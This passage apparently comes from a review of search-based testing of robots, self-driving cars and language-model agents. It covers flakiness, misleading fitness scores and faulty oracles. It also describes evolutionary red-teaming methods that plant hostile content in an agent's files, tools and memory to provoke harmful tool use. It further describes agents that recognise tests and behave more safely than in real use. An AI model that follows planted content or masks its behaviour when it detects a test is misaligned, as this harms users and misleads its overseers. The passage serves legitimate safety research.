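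Multiplying the probabilities worked well on roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25. Dave-2 failed on some of these roads in Udacity but on none in BeamNG, so the product was zero, which matched the detailed copy, where Dave-2 passed them all. But the product would also have been zero if Udacity had been right and BeamNG wrong. Multiplying therefore reduces false alarms but misses some real faults, and it can't catch an error that both simulators share, such as tyres that grip too well on wet roads.

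When the team used the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane instead of its failures, BeamNG's results alone also correlated more strongly with failures in the detailed copy than the combination's did, for every network. The combination still beat Udacity every time. Developers who have no accurate copy of their vehicle cannot tell which simulator is better, and using two mainly keeps them from relying entirely on the worse one.

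### Lucky scores

The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, which software testers call flakiness. Fixing the random seeds does not always prevent it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other causes, including physics calculations, image rendering, and concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run.

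Estimates of how many tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn found in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025) that a third of the scenarios they ran in the CARLA driving simulator were potentially flaky, for reasons including bugs and the rendering engine.

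An evolutionary search makes the problem worse because it selects the most extreme scores. Suppose that in each of 1,000 rooms the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle averages 0.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres between runs. If the search runs each room once, the best score will be about 0.18 metres by chance. That room will look unusually dangerous, but a second run there will probably give about 0.5 metres. Many genetic algorithms also keep their best tests without rerunning them, so a room with a lucky score can survive to the end of the search and produce dozens of variants that are just as harmless.

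Averaging five runs per room reduces the standard deviation to about 0.045 metres. The best of the 1,000 averages would then be about 0.36 metres, which is better but still misleading. Averaging also takes five times as much computing time. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per CARLA run, so running 1,000 scenarios five times each would take 45 days on one machine.

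Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues, in *Generating Intended Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, suggest a method that needs no extra runs. It replaces a test's score with a weighted average of that score and the scores of the most similar tests already run. For example, a room might score 0.18 while four rooms that differ from it by one chair score 0.46, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.55. With a weight of 1 for the room and ½ for each neighbour, the average is 0.39, which suggests that the 0.18 was luck. Arcaini and colleagues found that such averages are more representative than single scores. But if the robot gets into trouble only when that one chair narrows a gap, the 0.18 is real and averaging hides it. The method works best where small changes to a room have small effects, but many of the failures that are hardest to find by hand appear or disappear with a small change.

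Testers can also save runs by predicting which tests are likely to be flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined whether machine learning can identify such tests with fewer reruns. If it can, testers could reserve reruns for the doubtful cases.

Whichever method guides the search, the tester should run the final tests again and judge them only by the new runs, which the search did not select. Biagiola and Tonella count a failure only if the agent fails in more than half of ten runs. This rule removes most failures caused by chance in the simulator, but it would also remove a scenario in which a car hits a pedestrian in one run out of ten, which is a serious fault if the randomness comes from the car's own software. Discarding all flaky tests has the same drawback, since tests that the agent only just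 passes or fails are likely to be flaky.

### Better scores for harmless tests

A search can improve its fitness score without bringing the agent any closer to breaking a requirement. Suppose a tester wants to find collisions and uses the smallest gap to another vehicle as the fitness function. In one scenario, a van cuts in on a motorway, and the gap shrinks to 3 metres while the car is closing in at 10 metres per second. In another, the car creeps towards a queue at a red light at 0.2 metres per second and stops 1 metre behind it. The search ranks the queue scenario higher because its gap is smaller, and goes on to generate denser traffic jams in which the car stops closer and closer to the vehicle ahead without hitting it.

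Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision, which is 0.3 seconds for the van and 5 seconds for the queue, so the search would now rank the van as more dangerous. But this score also misses some dangers, because the time to collision is infinite if the car stays 20 centimetres from a lorry in the next lane. DeepScenario ran separate searches for time to collision, distance to obstacles and jerky driving, so that one search could find what another missed.

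Riccio and Tonella documented a clear case of a search score that rewarded the wrong thing. The image tools change a picture with a known label, here the digit 5, and assume that it still shows a 5. Sinvad can search for images that bring the network close to any other answer, and one way to do that is to turn the 5 into a 1. Of 100 house numbers that Sinvad reported as errors, the two people agreed about the validity of 74 and judged 67 of those valid. Only 9% of the 67, or about six, still looked like a 5 to people. In most of the others, the network was right not to answer "5", although its new answer was not always correct. Across all five tools, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their original label.

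A driving test can go wrong in the same way if its oracle comes from the parent scenario. If the oracle requires the car to overtake a parked van, and a mutation makes the van pull away, the car should now wait behind it instead. The tool should therefore derive the expected outcome from the new scenario rather than copy the parent's.

Random tests can reveal a misleading score, but the result for one agent may not hold for another with the same job. In the digital siblings study, for networks trained on ordinary simulator images, the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane in BeamNG correlated with failures in the detailed copy at 0.80 for Chauffeur, 0.62 for Dave-2 and 0.51 for Epoch. Random tests also contain few extreme scores, so a score that works well on them may not work in the extreme cases the search reaches.

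### One fault, many failures

If a cleaning robot's stair sensor fails on dark carpets, a search can produce a hundred rooms in which the robot falls down the stairs, all because of the same fault. Removing similar rooms helps only a little, because a sensor fault can cause falls in rooms that have nothing in common except the carpet. AsFault does this kind of filtering for roads. It measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements two tests share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. Two roads of ten segments each, with eight in common, score 8/12, or 0.67.

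Clustering compares what the robot did instead of what the room looks like. A program records the robot's position throughout each failing run and resamples each path to the same number of points. It then computes the average distance between each pair of paths and groups similar paths together.

The number of groups depends on how similar paths must be to be grouped together. Suppose four runs end in a fall. Paths A and B are 0.3 metres apart on average, C and D are 0.4 metres apart, and every other pair is about 1.5 metres apart. If the limit for grouping paths is 0.2 metres, there are four groups. With a limit of 1 metre there are two, and with 2 metres there is one. Two testers could therefore run the same tests and report different numbers of distinct failures because they chose different limits.

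Some methods choose the number of groups automatically. In the elbow method, which Song and colleagues used, a program divides the data into one group, then two, then three, and so on, each time measuring how far the members lie from the centre of their group. It stops where more groups no longer reduce this distance much. The result is repeatable, but the method doesn't identify the causes of the failures. Sorting DeepScenario's 1,049 collisions by Song and colleagues' five attributes gives 24 groups, and sorting them by collision type alone gives six, but neither figure is the number of faults in Apollo.

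Grouping by behaviour can also split one fault across several groups or put different faults in the same group. If the robot reaches the stairs from the left in some rooms and from the right in others, one sensor fault produces two groups. If it sometimes falls because of the sensor and sometimes because it brakes too late, the paths may be almost identical, so both faults are grouped together. Studies that count clusters, including those that compared Indago with Indago-Nexus or DreamTest, therefore measure the variety of failing behaviour, which is only loosely related to the number of faults.

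Delta debugging gets closer to the cause. It removes parts of a failing test, for example a chair and then a table, and leaves each one out if the agent still fails without it. If twenty crowded rooms all shrink to a staircase and a dark carpet, the failures probably share a cause. Noise interferes here too. If the agent happens to pass once after a chair is removed, the chair looks essential when it is not, so each step may need several runs.

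The most direct way to check which failing tests share a fault is to repair the fault and run them all again. The tests that now pass probably failed because of it, unless the repair merely made the agent avoid the situations where it failed. But an engineer has to diagnose at least one failure before making the repair, so this check can't help decide which failure to examine first.

### Which of these problems hand-written suites share

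Noise and simulator errors also affect hand-written tests. The CARLA leaderboard runs predefined scenarios in a simulator that can behave differently each time, so the same agent may get different results. The errors are less one-sided than in a search, because people choose the scenarios before they see any scores. In the example with 1,000 rooms, a hand-written room would score about 0.5 metres on average, not 0.18. A fixed scenario may also run into a simulator bug by accident, but a search will return to the bug repeatedly if doing so improves the score.

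Hand-written suites can be unrealistic too. Their writers often rely on accident records, which Song and colleagues point out do not usually involve self-driving cars. Such a suite tests the car on situations that human drivers handled badly, but a program may have trouble with quite different ones.

Impossible tests are probably rarer in a hand-written suite, because a developer who places a charger behind a wall will usually notice. A hand-written suite also avoids the problem of a misleading fitness function, but its expected outcomes can still be wrong. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* notes that developers rely on experts to judge whether a simulated car drove correctly, and that the experts' judgements depend on experience and can be subjective. Near-duplicates also build up, especially if developers add a scenario after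 every incident, but an engineer can read fifty descriptions in an afternoon and remove most of the duplicates.

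## Tests for language-model agents

A language model can also serve as the agent. It reads text, calls tools such as a database search or an email program, and uses the results to choose its next action. For an airline's customer service agent, the environment configuration consists of the booking database, the tools for searching and changing it, the airline's policy documents, and a simulated passenger. A second language model usually plays the passenger.

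τ-bench, a hand-written suite from 2024, contains airline tests of this kind. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, describe its oracle, a program that compares the database at the end of a run with the one that a correct series of actions would have left. A program cannot easily tell whether a written answer is helpful or true, so other tests use a model judge, which is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent failed.

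Text also needs its own encoding. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes requests to an in-car assistant by features such as the type of place, the cuisine, the rating and whether the driver uses slang. If one parent request is for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and the other is for a German bar rated 5, crossover can swap the cuisines. A language model then writes one request for a German restaurant rated 4 and another for an Italian bar rated 5. The model does not always follow the features. Two experts who checked 50 of its requests accepted 93.5% on average.

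### What counts as evolution

Papers on language-model agents use the word "evolution" loosely. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to environments that become harder as the agent improves, and to collections of environments that become more varied. A genetic algorithm searching for failures keeps a population of tests and selects those in which the agent does worst. Environments can become harder or more varied without either step.

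Two other methods can produce similar-looking tests. In one-off generation, a language model writes tests from a description of the agent's tools without seeing how the agent performs. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for tool-using agents, includes a baseline that prompts a model once with a list of the tools and a request for ways the agent might fail. The audit's own tool enumerates failures systematically from the structure of tool-call workflows, which is not evolutionary search either. Scripted change alters an environment according to a plan, such as adding some tools and later removing others, regardless of how the agent performs.

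### Searches that keep the agent's failures

Testers began using evolutionary search on language models in red teaming, where they try to provoke harmful behaviour so that developers can prevent it. According to *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), a search that scores prompts only by harmfulness can keep selecting one effective family of attacks. Rainbow Teaming (2024) countered this by applying MAP-Elites to prompts, which keeps different kinds of attack in separate places in an archive so that they do not compete with each other.

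Its successors change what evolves or how the search keeps it varied. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of the wording of prompts, so a developer can tell from each cell's label what kind of attack it holds. *Incremental Speciation* replaces the grid with species, grouping prompts by how compatible their texts are. All three are evolutionary searches, but they test what a model writes in reply to a prompt.

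*T-MAP* (2026) extends the approach to agents, where the harm comes from what the agent does with its tools. Its archive has 64 cells, one for each pairing of eight kinds of risk with eight styles of request. A language model compares a successful run from one cell with a run from another, identifies what helped and what hindered, and writes a new prompt for the second cell. For each tool call, the search also records which calls tend to succeed after it. A model judge grades each run on four levels, from a refusal to a completed harmful task, and the archive keeps the better prompt for each cell.

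The agent under test ran on GPT-5-mini and had one of five sets of tools, such as email or file tools. The table gives shares of the 64 cells, averaged over the five sets.

| Method | Agent refused | Agent completed the harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| One-off generation, one prompt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Repeated generation without feedback | 63.1% | 10.0% |
| Refining each cell's prompt from its own runs | 50.3% | 15.6% |
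| Evolution in the style of Rainbow Teaming | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% |

One-off generation produced only one prompt per cell, while the other methods each produced 300, or almost five per cell. Repeated generation is therefore the fairer baseline, and it succeeded in 10.0% of cells. With the same number of prompts, ordinary evolution succeeded in about three times as many cells, and T-MAP in almost six times as many (57.8%). Because each cell counts only its best prompt, 57.8% is not the chance that a harmful request succeeds.

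T-MAP changes only the user's request, whereas *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment. Each of its scenarios has a harmless task and a hidden rule that separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones. A language model generated the scenarios and repaired those that failed validation, which left 10,513. This stage runs once and does not use results from the agents under test. An evolutionary search then alters what the agent can see, such as its files, tools and memory, without changing the task or the rule. The search keeps a population of plans for such changes and an archive of the best attack of each type.

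Chen and colleagues tested 15 agent programs, each with five language models. They counted an attack as successful only if both a checking program and a model judge confirmed it, and 85.0% of attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also varied by agent program. With GPT-5.5, the rate was 100% against the coding agent OpenCode and 61.2% against Aider, another coding agent. Aider also completed fewer of the unaltered tasks, so its lower rate may partly reflect a lack of ability rather than greater safety.

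The unsafe action came a median of 37 actions after the agent first read the altered material that caused it. A test that ended after ten actions would have missed most of these failures.

It is less clear how much of this success is due to evolution. In a comparison on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attack success rate fell by 13.1 points when the search could change only the agent's instructions, but by only 3.9 points when it had no archive. Being able to change many parts of the environment therefore seems to matter more than the archive. The comparison did not include random changes with the same budget, so it does not measure how much selection adds.

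STELLAR runs NSGA-II on three question-answering systems, one of them an assistant that BMW built for its cars. It found on average 2.5 times as many failures as its baselines, which included random testing and combinatorial testing, the method that had covered the most kinds of fault in Klück and colleagues' braking study. But when Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from the safety tests into clusters, random testing covered more clusters than STELLAR on four of the six language models. STELLAR covered more only on GPT-5, the model with the fewest failures, where it reached 98% of clusters and random testing reached 96%. This matches the parking experiments, where random testing covered the failure region best when failures were common.

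A later version, described in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), favors tests that are very different from those in an archive and regularly replaces passing tests with new ones. In more than a million tests, including requests to control a car's lights and windows, it found fewer failures than the ordinary search but more types of failure on all five systems.

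*Small but Mighty* (2026) evolves whole test suites for agents that rewrite their own harness, the program around the language model. The method archives the best suite of each size so that a developer can pick one small enough to run after every rewrite. It searches for good suites rather than for environments in which one agent fails.

### Changing environments without selecting failures

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, which imitates ordinary software updates, not designed to make agents fail, in an online shop and an airline booking system. It represents each system as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data, such as customer or order numbers, and the edges are relations or tools that lead from one piece of data to another. To let customers pay in instalments, for example, ProEvolve adds nodes for payment plans and edges for the new tools,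 and links them to the existing orders. It then generates code from the altered graph and tests it.

Each series of versions makes three changes in the same order: the first adds a capability, the second adds shortcuts between data that previously took several steps to reach, and the third removes tools or data. A language model chooses the details of these changes, but the agents' results don't affect them, so the process is scripted. ProEvolve produced 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 tasks, and 20 versions of the airline system with 300. Checks found no bugs in the tools of 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions.

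A simulated user gives the agent each task in stages. The table shows the share of stages that agents completed in the shop.

| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools or data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

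Li and colleagues compare every version with the original and conclude that Gemini was the only model that did not do worse when tools were removed. But each version builds on the one before, so the last version, which removes the tools, also contains the added capability and the shortcuts. All five models did worse on it than on the version just before, and GPT-5's score fell by 32 points by that comparison, rather than 11 points from the original. GPT-5 also made more than twice as many tool calls as in the original shop because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Each version has its own tasks, which may account for some of these differences.

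ProEvolve's changes are useful for testing how an agent handles an ordinary software update. They are less suited to finding rare failures, because ProEvolve doesn't direct them toward such failures and some of them make the agent's work easier.

BeTaL, the method in *Automating Benchmark Design*, does use the agent's results, but to reach a chosen difficulty. People first write a program that generates tasks from a few settings. For the airline tests these include the number of actions, passengers and bags, and whether the passenger wants a direct flight. A designer model proposes values, the program generates a small set of tasks, and the agent attempts them. BeTaL then computes the gap between the agent's success rate and the target:

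gap = |observed success rate − target success rate|

Suppose the target pass rate is 50% and the agent passes 70% of the tasks, a gap of 20 points. The designer might respond by raising the number of passengers from one to three. If the agent now passes 45%, the gap is 5 points. After ten rounds, BeTaL returns the settings with the smallest gap.

BeTaL is a feedback loop rather than an evolutionary search, because it develops one candidate at a time and keeps no population. One of the methods Dsouza and colleagues compared it with is a simple evolutionary search without crossover. It keeps a store of good settings and, in each round, tries either a random setting or a slightly altered one from the store. On new airline tasks for the model o4-mini, this method missed the target by 21.3 points on average, while BeTaL missed it by 7.7 to 13.2 points, depending on the designer model.

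This suggests that when there are very few trials, a language model can use its general knowledge of what makes a booking difficult. A genetic algorithm has to learn that from the results, and ten rounds provide almost no data. The evidence is weak, though, because Dsouza and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times and the confidence intervals on the airline task overlap.

### Unsolved tasks that are broken

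*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often generated tasks go unsolved because the environment is faulty. Its environments are mainly for training agents, so a capable agent should be able to solve the tasks. Each environment combines applications, data, goals and a business rule, such as requiring approval before the agent pays an invoice of more than 10,000. A language model assembles these parts and writes a reference solution and an oracle.

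LegoEnv checks the oracle before any agent attempts the task. The oracle must fail the starting state and pass the state the reference solution produces. For each change the task requires, the solution must also contain a step whose removal makes the oracle report a failure. These checks remove oracles that pass everything or nothing.

After the checks, 4,662 environments remained. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B tried each one eight times and solved 71.6% at least once. A second agent diagnosed the 1,324 unsolved environments. In 52% of these, the oracle required something that neither the request nor the rule mentioned. In another 23%, the environment contained inconsistent data or lacked a record or tool that the task needed. The remaining 25% were sound but too hard for the first agent.

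Repairs raised the share of solvable environments to 88.3%. The 997 repairs addressed 33 causes, so correcting the builder's instructions or a shared part fixed many environments at once. Some of the gain may come from the eight extra attempts. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all of its first eight attempts 17% of the time. A language model made the diagnoses, and it may have misclassified some hard tasks as broken.

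Jiang and colleagues call this a round of evolution. LegoEnv does recombine parts of earlier tasks, but it selects for tasks that the agent can solve and repairs the others. An evolutionary search for failures would select for tasks that the agent fails. If such a search had started from the 1,324 unsolved environments, it would have had about three broken tests for every fair one, even though all of them had passed the automatic checks.

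### How hand-written suites compare

No study appears to have run evolved tests and a hand-written suite against the same language-model agent and compared the failures they found. Chen and colleagues compare only the complexity of their scenarios with that of AgentDojo, a hand-written suite from 2024 that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. LegoEnv's agent also attempted AutomationBench, a designed set of 600 business tasks, and completed 37.6% of them. That figure allows one attempt per task, while the 71.6% figure allows eight, so they don't show which set is harder. Evolved and hand-written tests can therefore be compared only on effort, saturation and running costs.

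Dsouza and colleagues describe hand-written suites as costly, but there seem to be no figures like Alstom's for the hours involved. BeTaL also takes people's time, because somebody had to write the task generator for the airline tests and choose what it could vary. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to make that choice, it suggested new settings, such as how cooperative the passenger is, and people implemented the feasible ones. With Claude's settings, BeTaL missed the target by up to 24.4 points on the easier levels, compared with 15.6 points with the settings people had chosen.

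Hand-written suites for language models also become saturated: the best models pass nearly every test, so their scores no longer distinguish them. A model may have seen a published suite during training, which inflates its score. New tests can help with both problems. But if developers keep retuning a suite to a 50% success rate, scores will stay near 50% even when models improve.

The time a run takes depends mostly on how many tool calls it needs. A task in AgentDojo takes a median of two tool calls, while one in OpenART takes 97. At five seconds per call, the AgentDojo task takes about ten seconds and the OpenART task about eight minutes. One pass through OpenART's 10,513 scenarios would then take 59 days on one machine, and the search runs each scenario several times. Evolving short requests is much faster. The STELLAR experiments ran about 234,000 tests in 24 days, or roughly nine seconds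 per test.

A developer could reasonably run the hand-written suite after every change and use the evolutionary search only for major releases. The long scenarios are still worth running for agents that work unattended for hours, because a suite of two-step tasks cannot expose a failure that takes 37 actions to develop.

### Errors by model judges

A model judge can grade answers that no program could, but it makes mistakes. In the STELLAR study, the judge's F1 score was 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. F1 combines precision, the share of reported failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the judge reports. If both were 0.71, 29% of the reported failures would be false alarms and the judge would miss 29% of the real ones. Human raters do not always agree with each other. When ten people at BMW rated the assistant's answers, their agreement on the answers'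 directness was only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 1,000 tests. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs will report 18 real failures and 49 false ones. An evolutionary search then breeds new tests from all 67, and the false ones may multiply faster if judging errors are easier to trigger than agent failures.

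The risk grows when one model is used for several tasks. In T-MAP, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompts, analysed the runs and judged them, so a prompt that exploited a quirk of that model could score well without causing harm. Grading the final tests with a different judge or a person would expose many such cases. OpenART's requirement that a program and a judge agree reduces false alarms further, but it misses failures that only one of them detects.

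Using a program to judge an agent does not guarantee a more reliable verdict, as the faulty oracles in LegoEnv show. A program that only compares databases can also pass an agent that changes a booking correctly but tells the passenger the wrong departure time.

### New wording for the same test

A language model can produce a hundred versions of one request that may all test the same thing. STELLAR converts each request into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and removes a request if its cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.8. This saves time but can delete a useful test. "Find a hotel that allows dogs" and "Find a hotel that doesn't allow dogs" have nearly the same wording, but an agent that overlooks the negation will fail only the second.

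Similarity in meaning between prompts is also a poor measure of how varied the agent's behaviour is. In the T-MAP study, the four baselines had the same average prompt similarity, 0.52, but the number of different tool sequences that completed a harmful task ranged from 1.2 for one-off generation to 12.8 for ordinary evolution, partly because evolution produced more successes to count. Testers can therefore group runs by the tools the agent called, much as they group a robot's failures by its path.

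Changing the tools or the data makes tests differ in more than wording, but testers still need to check how a study measures variety. Li and colleagues report an average distance of 0.976 between the tool sets of ProEvolve's shop versions, where 1 means no tools in common. Each version keeps whatever its changes do not remove, so most of the original 51 tools should appear in nearly all of them. The distance can be that large only if it leaves out these inherited tools. It may show that the additions differ, but the shops as a whole have much more in common than it suggests.

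### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a cleaning robot in a simulated room, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as a customer called John Doe, an empty inbox or a request that is too obviously a trap. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with real customers, the test makes it look safer than it is.

Suppose an agent recognises 60% of the scenarios in a suite as tests and fails 2% of those, but fails 10% of the ones it takes to be real. It will fail 5.2% of the suite, about half its failure rate in real use. Hand-written suites are prone to this problem because developers reuse them for years, and a model may have read the scenarios or descriptions of them during training.

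An evolutionary search could unintentionally make tests harder for an agent to recognise. If the agent fails more often when it does not recognise a test, the search will favour environments that look real. The search could also make tests easier to recognise, because it may add unusual files and tools until the environment is unlike any that a company would have. An agent that thinks an environment is a game may also act more recklessly there, and the search would then collect failures that would not happen in real use. No published comparison appears to show which effect is stronger.

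Testers can check for this by running each failing scenario in two versions that differ only in the suspected signs. One version might have invented names and an empty inbox, and the other realistic names and months of ordinary email. If the agent's failure rate differs clearly between the two over repeated runs, the signs affect its behaviour. Equal rates are weaker evidence that such signs have no effect, since the agent may have relied on one that appears in both versions.
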